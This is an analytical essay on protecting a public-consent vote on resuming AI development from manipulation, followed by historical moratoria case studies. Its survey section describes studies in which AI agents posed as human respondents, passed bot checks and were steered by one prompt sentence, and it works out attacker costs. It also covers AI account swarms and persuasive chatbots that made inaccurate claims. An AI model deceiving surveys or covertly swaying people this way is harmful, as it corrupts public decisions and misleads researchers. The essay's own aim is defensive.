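The American midterm elections of November 2026 show what AI money can do in an ordinary campaign. AI companies and their leaders funded both sides of the argument over regulation. AI money came mainly through two networks of super PACs, which are campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

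AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of it went to contests before the November vote (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The most expensive of these was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

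Leading the Future did no better in November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the combined money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in competitive races went to losing candidates. The news site Transformer judged that pro-safety groups did well overall, but Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats had a strong year, so the results may show little about the effect of AI money.

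They are also weak evidence that money could not buy the result of a consent test. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so the networks had hardly tried to influence those races. A consultation could also be easier to influence than a large, very public Senate race, because it may depend on a few hundred people whom hardly anyone is watching.

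### Setting the question and choosing the experts

Wording can affect the result of even an honest poll, so the law should set the question when the moratorium begins. But the wording may be out of date years later if it names a kind of system nobody builds any more. The law could leave blanks for the estimated risk and the next stage of development, and require the experts who make the safety finding to fill them in. Anyone who wanted to slant the question would then have to influence those experts.

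The choice of who briefs the participants is harder to protect. If supporters and opponents of resuming development each write half of the briefing, a developer could set up a weak opposition group and try to get it appointed. To prevent this, legislators who voted for the moratorium could choose the opposing team, and those who voted against it could choose the supporting team, before anyone knows what the safety finding will be. Each team should be able to question the other's experts in front of the participants and publish a short reply to the other's half.

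Such an adversarial briefing panel would probably need about a month for drafting, replies and fact-checking. It also has only two sides, so someone who would accept new AI systems only under public ownership would depend on one of the teams to mention that view.

### False answers in online surveys

Many pollsters recruit from online panels that anyone can join. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could answer online surveys undetected. Westwood gave OpenAI's o4-mini a prompt of about 500 words and a fictional person to play, with a set age, income, education and home state. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers, paused for a realistic reading time and typed one key at a time, with spelling mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attempts at questions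 designed to catch bots and inattentive people. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

Adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to bias the agent's answers. Without it, the agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials. When Westwood told the agent never to answer negatively about China, the figure fell to 11.7%. Rivalry with China is one of the main arguments against a pause, so a foreign government could use the same method to make Americans seem less worried about that rivalry.

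Westwood then calculated how many false answers would have changed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 would have put the other candidate ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put that candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. These numbers are small because the candidates were almost level. A vote on AI would be equally easy to change if support were just below the threshold.

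Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the agent never had to get into a real survey panel. It would have needed a believable account history and a way past checks on its device and on patterns across many surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised the survey website Prolific. But they are right that Westwood measured how well an agent can answer a survey, not how many agents are already doing so.

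Two later studies suggest that the share of survey responses produced by AI varies greatly between companies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes research funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably written by AI, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven platforms. They selected five tests that people rarely failed but AI agents often failed, such as an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on a panel drawn from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may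 have been real people pasting in answers.

The contamination could favour one side of a vote on AI. Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it was to complete surveys using AI. Those who failed the tests rated it as more ethical than those who passed, with averages of 2.47 and 1.04.

Zhang and colleagues had outside experts build agents to evade the tests. The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen them, but never caught the one whose designer knew exactly what they were. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. An ordinary fraudster would lose money using it, but a company or government trying to change a decision on AI would not need to make a profit. At that price, 1,000 false answers would cost it only $6,230.

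### Why checking identities is not enough

Identity checks meant to prevent manipulation can exclude genuine participants. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested one common check for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 11,114 people who had signed up online, asked for their names and addresses, and looked for them in a national file of voters. Discarding everyone it could not match removed 64% of the sample and slightly increased the error.

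About half of the respondents declined to give their details, and they seemed more honest than those who agreed. Only 3% of those who declined answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, a typical sign of false answers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some false respondents also passed the check, perhaps with other people's details. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people trade identities, in the form of Mechanical Turk worker numbers. In a consultation on AI, the check might also remove people who are wary of technology and favour a pause.

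Recruiting by post works better because the organiser chooses the participants. Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random and sends letters to them, so nobody can volunteer or open several accounts, according to its *Q&A* (2026). Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune to the attack. People who receive a letter can still ask a chatbot how to answer. In one pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. But each person recruited by post could spoil only one response.

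### Lifting support from 55% to 60%

Suppose the threshold is 60%, but only 55% of the public want to resume AI development. On an open platform, 1,000 people answer honestly, and 550 of them say yes. If an attacker adds *f* false yes answers, measured support becomes (550 + *f*) ÷ (1,000 + *f*). This reaches 60% when *f* is 125, about 11% of all answers. If the organisers detect and delete nine out of ten false answers, the attacker has to submit 1,250. At $6.23 each, the 1,250 answers would cost less than $8,000.

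The attacker cannot add anyone to a sample of 1,000 people recruited by post, so they have to control people already in it. If a share *s* of the sample says yes on the attacker's instructions and the rest split like the public, with 55% saying yes, measured support is *s* + 0.55 × (1 − *s*). This reaches 60% when *s* is one-ninth, which is again about 11%, or about 111 people.

The required share is the same by post but far harder to obtain. An attacker who did not know which addresses the organisers had drawn would have to control about one in nine adults, or roughly 30 million Americans. An attacker with the address list would need to control only about 111 of the people on it. The AI super PACs' $79 million would have covered bribes of about $700,000 each. The organisers should therefore keep the list secret and divide it so that no employee can see all of it.

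Someone who wanted the pause to continue would need even fewer false answers. If 65% of 1,000 honest participants on an open platform want to resume, 84 false "no" answers are enough to bring measured support below 60%. Defences against false answers therefore protect supporters of resuming as well as opponents.

A postal sample can also give the wrong result even when every answer is honest. Suppose a campaign legally urges people who want AI development to resume to look out for the letter, and 12.3% of them reply, compared with 10% of opponents. The replies would show 60% support when the true figure is 55%. The organisers could send interviewers to a random selection of people who had not replied and see whether their views differed, but that would take several more weeks and some people would still refuse to answer.

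### Swarms of accounts

Fake accounts can also influence the debate around a consultation. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned that one operator could direct thousands of AI-run accounts, each with its own personality and memory. The accounts could join real communities, learn which messages worked and adapt. Readers might then mistake them for many independent people who agreed. Older bot networks were easier to detect because they tended to repeat themselves. The article is a forecast based on what AI agents can do, and it does not measure the effect of swarms on any vote.

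Swarms would be especially dangerous on Polis, because it scores a proposal by multiplying together the opinion groups' estimated levels of agreement. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and a proposal that inspectors must be able to stop any training run scores 0.39 across two groups. An attacker then adds 100 accounts (about 9% of the new total) that vote alike on everything, and the software places them in a third group. If all 100 reject the proposal, the new group's estimated agreement is 1 ÷ 102, and the score falls below 0.004, which would give the attacker a veto.

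To prevent this, the organisers could post a single-use login code to each person in a random sample. The platform would then be closed to everyone else, including people with useful ideas, so a government might run an open version for collecting proposals and a closed one for voting on them. Publishing the anonymised votes would let outsiders look for accounts that voted too much alike, although a careful attacker could make the accounts vote differently on everything except the decisive question.

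### Persuading real participants

Someone who cannot submit false answers to a consultation can still try to change the answers that real participants give. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed 19 AI models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

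The average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. These figures measure shifts on a scale of agreement, not how many people would change their vote. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Established political loyalties may be harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a separate experiment in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

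Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to their persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence made them much more persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% of the time under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

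The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A law could therefore require campaigners' chatbots to be accurate without depriving honest campaigners of their best method of persuasion. Enforcing such a law would be difficult, because extra training made even a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, and anyone could run such a model privately.

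Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations with an AI model without payment. This is less of an obstacle for AI companies than for other campaigners, since hundreds of millions of people already use their chatbots and some would ask about the vote. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied how popular chatbots affect people's opinions when nobody has told the chatbots to persuade. The study randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. About three-quarters discussed one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

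Each proposal came from one of four earlier deliberative polls, with just over half from Meta's forum on chatbots. Proposals that gained support after people talked to a chatbot tended to be the ones that had gained support in those polls. The people who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. If deliberation improves people's judgement, this is mildly reassuring about the influence of ordinary chatbots.

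The chatbots' effects resembled those of the deliberative polls only in the average direction of change. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The six models had similar effects, so people who compared two chatbots' answers might not notice a bias both shared. None of the proposals was about whether the chatbots' makers should be allowed to build more powerful models. Hewitt and colleagues think a difference between the effects of a chatbot and those of deliberation would be especially worrying if it benefited the company that made the model.

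Before a vote on resuming AI development, organisers could run the same kind of experiment on that question. If a chatbot moved people towards resuming when a deliberative poll had moved them away from it, the organisers could publish the result and investigate. But a developer could change its chatbot after the test. Hewitt and colleagues also admit that experts have to choose what goes into a deliberative poll's briefing. If those choices made the briefing biased, a chatbot with the same bias would pass the test.

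A citizens' assembly needs extra protection because it is small. Keeping the members' names secret until they have voted would make them harder to reach. It would also stop journalists from checking whether any of them worked for an AI company, so an independent auditor would have to check this privately.

### Interpreting the result and choosing the moment

A government that dislikes the result can try to reinterpret it, for example by counting conditional support as consent. The exit condition should therefore include the exact formula for calculating the result, and an independent organiser should apply it and announce the outcome. A national electoral commission could do this if it had a fixed budget and accepted no money from AI developers or campaign groups. Creating a new body would take many months, so a government without a suitable one should start setting it up when the moratorium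 begins.

Publishing the anonymised answers lets anyone repeat the calculation, but publishing the tests for false answers in advance would help attackers. The only agent that always evaded Zhang and colleagues' tests was the one whose designer had seen them. The organiser should therefore give the tests to an auditor before the consultation and publish them afterwards. It should also remove from the published answers any details that would identify a participant, such as a small town combined with an unusual job.

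The date of the vote can also be manipulated. Officials who want to resume could call it just after a medical breakthrough, and officials who want the pause to continue could wait for an accident, or someone could stage one. The law can prevent officials from choosing the date by setting the vote a fixed number of days after the safety finding. But everyone would then know when to release favourable news, and interested parties could still press the experts to hurry or delay their finding.

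### What each defence costs

The times below are rough estimates for a country that has made its preparations during the moratorium.

| Attack | Main defence | Cost in time and openness | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant the question | Wording fixed in law at the start | No delay, but the wording may become outdated | Influence the figures that experts add |
| Choose friendly experts | Adversarial briefing panel | About a month; other views may get little attention | Weaken one of the teams |
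| Pack the sample | Random recruitment by post | One to two months; nobody can volunteer | Steal the address list, or urge one side to reply |
| Flood the channel | Identity checks or posted single-use codes | A few weeks; some honest people refuse or are left out | Buy or borrow real identities |
| Mislead participants | Tests of popular chatbots, and secrecy about assembly members | A few weeks; less public scrutiny of members | Use private chatbots, or change a chatbot after its test |
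| Misreport the result | Independent organiser and published data | Little delay; tests for false answers stay secret until afterwards | Put pressure on the organiser |
| Pick a favourable moment | Date set by law, and a second test later | One to three months for the second test | Time news for both dates |

A second test helps against several of these attacks if it uses a different method. Two online polls could share the same false accounts, so their agreement would prove little. A postal survey and a referendum have different weaknesses. An attacker who stole the survey's address list would gain no votes in the referendum, and a swarm that influenced the referendum campaign could not choose who received the survey.

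Requiring both tests to pass would also help people who want the pause to continue, since they would need to corrupt only one of them. If the two results disagreed, the organiser could investigate for a fixed period and then repeat the test that had the more serious problem. The law would have to define a serious problem in advance, because otherwise the losing side would always claim there was one.

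The briefing panel, postal recruitment and a later second test would take about three to six months if organisers did them one after another. A country pausing alone with a six-month lead could not accept all of that delay. It could prepare the briefing while the letters were in the post, but it would probably have to hold the second test soon after the first, when the same burst of news or advertising could still influence both.

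## How earlier moratoria with consent conditions ended

No country has ended a moratorium on AI development by asking the public, so evidence on how consent conditions work has to come from other fields. The closest precedent is heritable human genome editing, which changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in ways that a child and its descendants inherit. Since 2015, leading scientists have called for it to be held back until there is both a safety finding and public agreement, the same two conditions as in the Statement on Superintelligence, and it remains on hold. Disputes over genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whaling, fracking in England and nuclear waste in Canada did lead to decisions, some of which were much more durable than others.

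### Two conditions for editing embryos

By 2015 the tool CRISPR had made altering DNA cheap and fairly easy, and the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington to discuss its use in people. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), a statement by the summit's 12 organisers, called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Laboratory work on embryos could continue as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

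The consensus had to be about a particular application, so a society that accepted editing to prevent a fatal disease would not have accepted editing for height. The organisers did not say who would decide when society had agreed or how much support was needed. They set no date, although they wanted the question revisited regularly. It was also unclear whose agreement they meant, since they wrote both that each nation had authority over its own activities and that all nations share the human genome. They asked the academies to create a permanent international forum that would include members of the public and advise governments, but did not give it the power to declare a consensus.

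SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* reports that in late 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU moratorium on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, which would end only if there were a scientific and political consensus.

### The births in China

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Critics around the world accused him of violating an international consensus. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher at Dalhousie University and one of the 12 organisers in 2015, asked which consensus they meant. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* (2019), she found that people used "consensus" in three ways.

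Some of the critics who accused He Jiankui of breaking a consensus meant agreement among governments, and he had clearly broken with that. A 2014 survey of 39 countries had found that 25 banned heritable editing by law and four more by official guidelines. Other critics meant agreement among scientists, which was harder to find. Britain had legalised a technique in 2015 that makes a heritable change by replacing faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus, and expert reports in the United States and Britain had concluded that editing embryos could be acceptable under strict conditions. A few critics meant the societal consensus described in the 2015 statement, but nobody had tested whether it existed.

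A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui in December 2019. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* (Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the charge was illegal medical practice, because he had no medical licence. The consensus condition gave people grounds for condemning him, but it did not stop him and played no part in the charge.

The second international summit opened in Hong Kong days after the news broke. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the procedure irresponsible and said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The criteria for this pathway included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and a plan for long-term follow-up, but not broad societal consensus. Five of the 14 organisers, including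 the chair, David Baltimore, had also signed the 2015 statement.

Alta Charo, a law professor on the 2018 committee, defended the omission. In a passage that Baylis quotes, Charo complained that critics had "weaponized" the phrase to demand an indefinite moratorium without describing what a consensus would look like. She called a global consensus "(by majority? calculated by polling? calculated by voting?)" "simply impossible". Baylis suspected that the real objection was to sharing power with the public. Charo's questions were fair, but the 2015 organisers could have answered them. The condition had no agreed test, and no one was officially responsible for upholding it, so a later committee could drop it without consulting anyone.

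The academies changed the kind of consensus they called for. A few weeks after the Hong Kong summit, the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese one called for a broad scientific consensus on how to proceed. By March 2019 the American academies' presidents, now writing with the head of Britain's Royal Society, insisted that "we must achieve broad societal consensus before making any decisions", as NPR's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* (2019) reports.

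### The proposal for a five-year pause

They were responding to a more detailed plan in the journal *Nature*. Eric Lander, a geneticist who had also signed the 2015 statement, led a group from seven countries that included two pioneers of CRISPR, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* (2019) sets out the terms. Nations would voluntarily commit not to approve any heritable editing for about five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the proposed use and established that there was broad societal consensus. The group suggested two years for debate in any country considering heritable editing. A country would need societal consensus even if it met every other requirement, according to European Scientist's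 *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*.

This plan was more precise than the 2015 statement because it set a length for the pause and required agreement within each nation. But it didn't define how much agreement was enough, and each government would judge whether its own people agreed, even if it was eager to proceed. Descendants of edited children would also marry and move abroad, so one nation's consensus would affect people who had never been asked.

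Critics attacked the plan from both sides. A British campaign, Stop Designer Babies, wanted a permanent ban and saw the moratorium as a way to manipulate the public into eventual acceptance. An article on Medical Xpress (2019) objected that five years was arbitrary, because the science or public opinion might change sooner. It added that those proposing the moratorium had demanded public input without seeking any on their own proposal. This last objection is not very strong, since asking for a pause commits the public to much less than ending one does.

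The historian of science Ben Hurlbut supported the proposal, but with a warning that matters more for AI. He told the Center for Genetics and Society that governments and companies had invested heavily in the technology and very little in ways for the public to discuss it. He warned that unless someone used the moratorium to build these, people would be no closer to a decision when it ended. Governments did not jointly adopt the proposal. If they had done so immediately, the five years would have ended in March 2024.

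### Whether society could ever agree

Carolyn Riley Chapman, then a bioethics researcher at New York University, argued in The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'* (2019) that no amount of time would produce such a consensus on editing human embryos. She listed disagreements that better science could not remove. Some people regard an embryo as morally equal to a person, so they object to discarding unimplanted embryos, however accurate the editing. Others fear that society will do less for disabled people once parents can choose their children's genes. People who would allow editing only for serious diseases would still disagree about whether a raised risk of cancer in adulthood is serious. Chapman wanted public consultation anyway, but expected governments, investors, scientists and well-organised groups of fairly wealthy people to have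 the most influence.

Baylis replied beneath the essay that societies had reached this kind of consensus before. Her examples were the 14-day rule, which forbids researchers to grow human embryos in the laboratory for longer than two weeks, and the ban on cloning babies. She expected agreement on editing to take a long time and to be fragile, because a new event could upset it. Elsewhere she explained that by consensus she meant neither unanimity nor majority rule, and that the process of working towards agreement perhaps mattered most.

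The 14-day rule is the better of Baylis's two examples, because it allows research as well as limiting it. A British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the rule in 1984, and many countries later adopted it. People who thought all embryo research was wrong kept that view but lived under a compromise that a known body had proposed and a parliament had enacted. The example shows that a divided society can settle a moral question about embryos, but not that anyone can recognise a consensus without a committee, a vote or a law. Baylis rules out the two definitions of consensus that would be easiest to measure and does not replace them, so a drafter cannot tell when the process has finished.

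In *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases*, the law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh argues against the standard on psychological grounds. Xafis and colleagues want people to stop using the phrase because poverty and inequality shut much of the world out of the discussion, so any claim of consensus would be false. *Human genome editing*, a 2020 article about preventing rogue actors, proposes the lower aim of giving everyone an opportunity to take part and be heard. That is achievable, but a government could do it and still go ahead with what it had already planned.

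### A consensus of experts instead

In *Germline genome editing* (2021), Kaan, Xafis and colleagues propose replacing societal consensus with an "informed adaptive consensus". Researchers, clinicians, ethicists and others directly involved would agree on what is acceptable for now and revise that agreement as the science changed. Journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics would enforce it by refusing to publish, fund or supply work that broke the rules. Kaan and colleagues point out that medical journals and drug regulators already spread ethical standards this way without a treaty. They think legislation would fix an immature agreement in place, and that a treaty could be obsolete by the time countries ratified it.

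Such a consensus would be much faster to reach than a societal one, and the people judging it would understand the science. But it leaves out most lay people, even though unequal access was the reason for abandoning the broader standard. It also depends on scientists needing journals and grants, and He Jiankui announced his results on YouTube. AI companies pay for their own research, and the suppliers that could refuse to serve them, such as chip makers and cloud providers, profit from their growth.

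Kaan and colleagues are more useful on how to write a moratorium. They argue that because a moratorium is temporary by definition, it must have either a fixed term or a defined event that ends it, and that its drafters must explain why they chose that event.

### Heritable editing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, partly because there was no global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). On whether there was such a consensus, a journalist asked in Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream*, "And how would we even know?" The three organisations repeated the call that November, after reports that companies were trying to normalise heritable editing. They wanted it to stay off limits until there were robust governance, a compelling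 medical justification and safety data across several generations. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) does not make public agreement a condition for ending the moratorium. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restored that condition, calling for a moratorium until society reaches a consensus.

*The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* (2024) finds that since 2015 experts have generally asked less often whether to use the technology and more often under what rules. Institutions for answering either question have been slow to develop. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and planned to review it within three years, but had published no assessment by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new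 governance framework*. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* notes that there is still no comprehensive treaty. In October 2026 the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and a co-author were still calling for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

In May 2024 South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council adopted guidelines that set out a route to clinical trials of heritable human genome editing, with ministerial approval and long-term monitoring. It had consulted mainly research ethics committees, leaving out geneticists and the general public. Critics objected that the guidelines contemplated the birth of edited children, and the council repealed them in July 2025. Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of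 law*, think the critics misrepresented sound rules, but accept that the narrow consultation left those rules fragile. Their criticism of the procedure is more convincing because they favoured the guidelines. A national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation but reached no decision, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

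No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing, so the pause has largely held for 11 years. The consent condition probably contributed little to this, because many countries already had bans and scientists still cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. Nobody has yet found heritable editing safe and then had to determine whether the public agreed to it. That could change. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that researchers using a newer and often more accurate method may have brought engineered embryos closer.

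### A lay board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. On 7 July the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the pause.

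The city manager appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked in a hospital, and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business and chaired the board. They questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under stricter safeguards than the federal government required. The council put their advice into law in February and banned the most dangerous class of experiment.

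The process took seven months, and the decision lasted. Cambridge kept a permanent safety committee, biotechnology companies began moving in a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's world centres. The decision may have lasted partly because the early fears proved exaggerated. A serious accident in 1978 might have destroyed confidence in the board, however fair its hearings had been.

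The board represented the public imperfectly. An official chose its members, and people in neighbouring Boston had no say, although a microbe could have spread there. But the elected council made the final decision, and everyone knew that the decision was that council's to make.

### Whaling after the scientists had finished

The International Whaling Commission, a body of member governments, voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. It promised to review the effects by 1990, using the best scientific advice, and consider other limits. Setting a new limit would require three-quarters of the governments' votes, and nobody proposed seeking their citizens' consent as well.

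The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee spent years developing a formula for setting catch limits that would be safe even if estimates of whale numbers were wrong. The Commission accepted the formula in 1994, but its members refused to use it until they agreed on inspection and other rules, and those talks eventually collapsed. Several governments had come to oppose commercial whaling whether or not it threatened a species, so better science could not change their votes.

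Japan's 2018 proposal to resume commercial whaling failed by 41 votes to 27. It would also have failed under a simple majority rule, so the three-quarters requirement does not explain the defeat. Japan gave notice and left in June 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in Japanese waters the day after it left. Most arms treaties also allow members to withdraw after giving notice.

Opponents of whaling could still count this outcome as a success, because the moratorium survived and Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic. A government that had expected the moratorium to end once the scientists were satisfied would see it as a broken bargain. However, the 1982 decision required members only to consider new catch limits, not to adopt any.

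### Local consent for fracking

The British government stopped fracking in England in November 2019, after drilling in Lancashire caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9. Fracking releases gas by forcing liquid into rock at high pressure. Ministers said the moratorium would stay unless new evidence showed companies could frack safely.

Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, during an energy crisis, and promised to allow fracking where local people supported it. Her government lifted the moratorium on 22 September, the same day it published a British Geological Survey review that found forecasting tremors was still a scientific challenge. Ministers were in effect offering local consent in place of the safety finding they had promised.

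Ministers had not decided what local consent to fracking meant. It might have required a referendum, a council vote or an agreement with households near the well, though how near was not settled. Under pressure from their own party, ministers promised to consult on how to measure consent. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, the day after a chaotic parliamentary vote on fracking, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within a week. It had been lifted for about five weeks, which was too short a time to test local opinion or frack a well.

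The government was already failing because of a disastrous budget, and the promise did not bring it down. But because the promise was undefined, worried members of parliament had nothing to show their constituents, and the company had no condition it could try to meet.

### Turning willingness into votes in Canada

In 1981 the governments of Canada and Ontario agreed not to look for a nuclear waste site until they had held public hearings and accepted burial as the way to dispose of the waste. A federal panel reported in 1998 that engineers had, on balance, shown burial to be safe enough at that stage, but that it lacked broad public support. Parliament then passed a law in 2002 under which the nuclear companies set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization. In 2010 it began inviting communities to volunteer, and it promised to build only where people were willing.

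Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization let each community decide how to show it was willing to host a repository for used nuclear fuel. By 2024, the original 22 communities had been narrowed to two areas in Ontario. In the township of Ignace, about 77% of voters in a community vote that April were in favour, and the council then declared the township willing. The municipality of South Bruce held a referendum in October that would bind the council only if at least half the electorate voted. Turnout was 69%, and the yes side won with 51.2%, a margin of 78 votes.

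The Indigenous nations whose territory included the sites had to agree separately. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, near Ignace, voted in November to proceed to detailed study of the site, but said this was not final approval of the project. The organisation chose the Ignace area ten days later. Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes South Bruce, had not yet voted.

The narrow result in South Bruce would have been a difficult mandate to rely on for a project lasting more than a century, but the other site was chosen, so nobody had to. Money also affected these votes. The hosting agreements promised each municipality well over C$100 million, which is fair compensation for accepting a burden but makes a yes vote weaker evidence that people thought the site safe. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, challenged the choice in court, and towns along the transport routes had no vote. The decision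 has held for only two years and could still fail, because the site needs regulatory approval.

### Comparing the five

| Case | Who judged | Whose agreement | Threshold | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | Nobody | "Society" in 2015, each nation in the 2019 plan | None | None in 2015, five years in the 2019 plan | No decision |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | City council, advised by a lay board | City residents, through the council | Majority of the council | Three months, later extended | Research resumed and the rules lasted |
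| Commercial whaling | Member governments | Governments only | Three-quarters of votes | A review by 1990 | Moratorium continued and Japan left |
| Fracking in England | Nobody, for local consent | "Local" people, undefined | None | None | Lifted, then restored after about five weeks |
| Nuclear waste in Canada | Each community, then the waste organisation | Residents and First Nation members | Chosen by each community | A target date, which slipped | Site chosen in 2024 |

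Cambridge and Canada are the only cases in which the authorities went ahead and the decision has held so far. In both, people knew whose agreement counted and who would announce it. The whaling commission also had a known judge and an exact threshold, but these did not help end the moratorium because its members disagreed about what the scientists' work was for. Only Cambridge had a firm deadline, and it missed the first one. Canada took decades and still found a willing host, so a deadline seems less important than defining whose agreement counts, at least where no rival gains from the delay.

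This pattern could easily be luck. There are ten ways to choose two cases from five, so a feature present in two random cases would match the two successes one time in ten. With four such features, assuming they are independent, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The match also depends on how the cases are classified. If the whaling commission's member governments count as a defined public, then three cases had one, and this feature no longer separates the successes from the rest.

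Cambridge and Canada also had advantages that an AI moratorium would lack. Each decision concerned an activity at a particular place, where officials could list the residents and set local safeguards, so these cases are better guides to approving a data center than to approving superintelligence. Canada could also offer money to the people who bore most of the risk, whereas nobody could compensate the whole world for a risk of extinction.

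Historians and lawyers have studied too few moratoria to settle the matter, and Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, called the research "strikingly thin". They reviewed 12 cases, including whaling and recombinant DNA, and distinguished three uses of moratoria: assessing and managing risks, marking a conflict of principle, and bargaining. Safeguards could settle the dispute before the Cambridge board, which was mainly about risk, but not the dispute over whaling, which became one of principle. An AI moratorium would involve both kinds of dispute, since some people would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and others never would.

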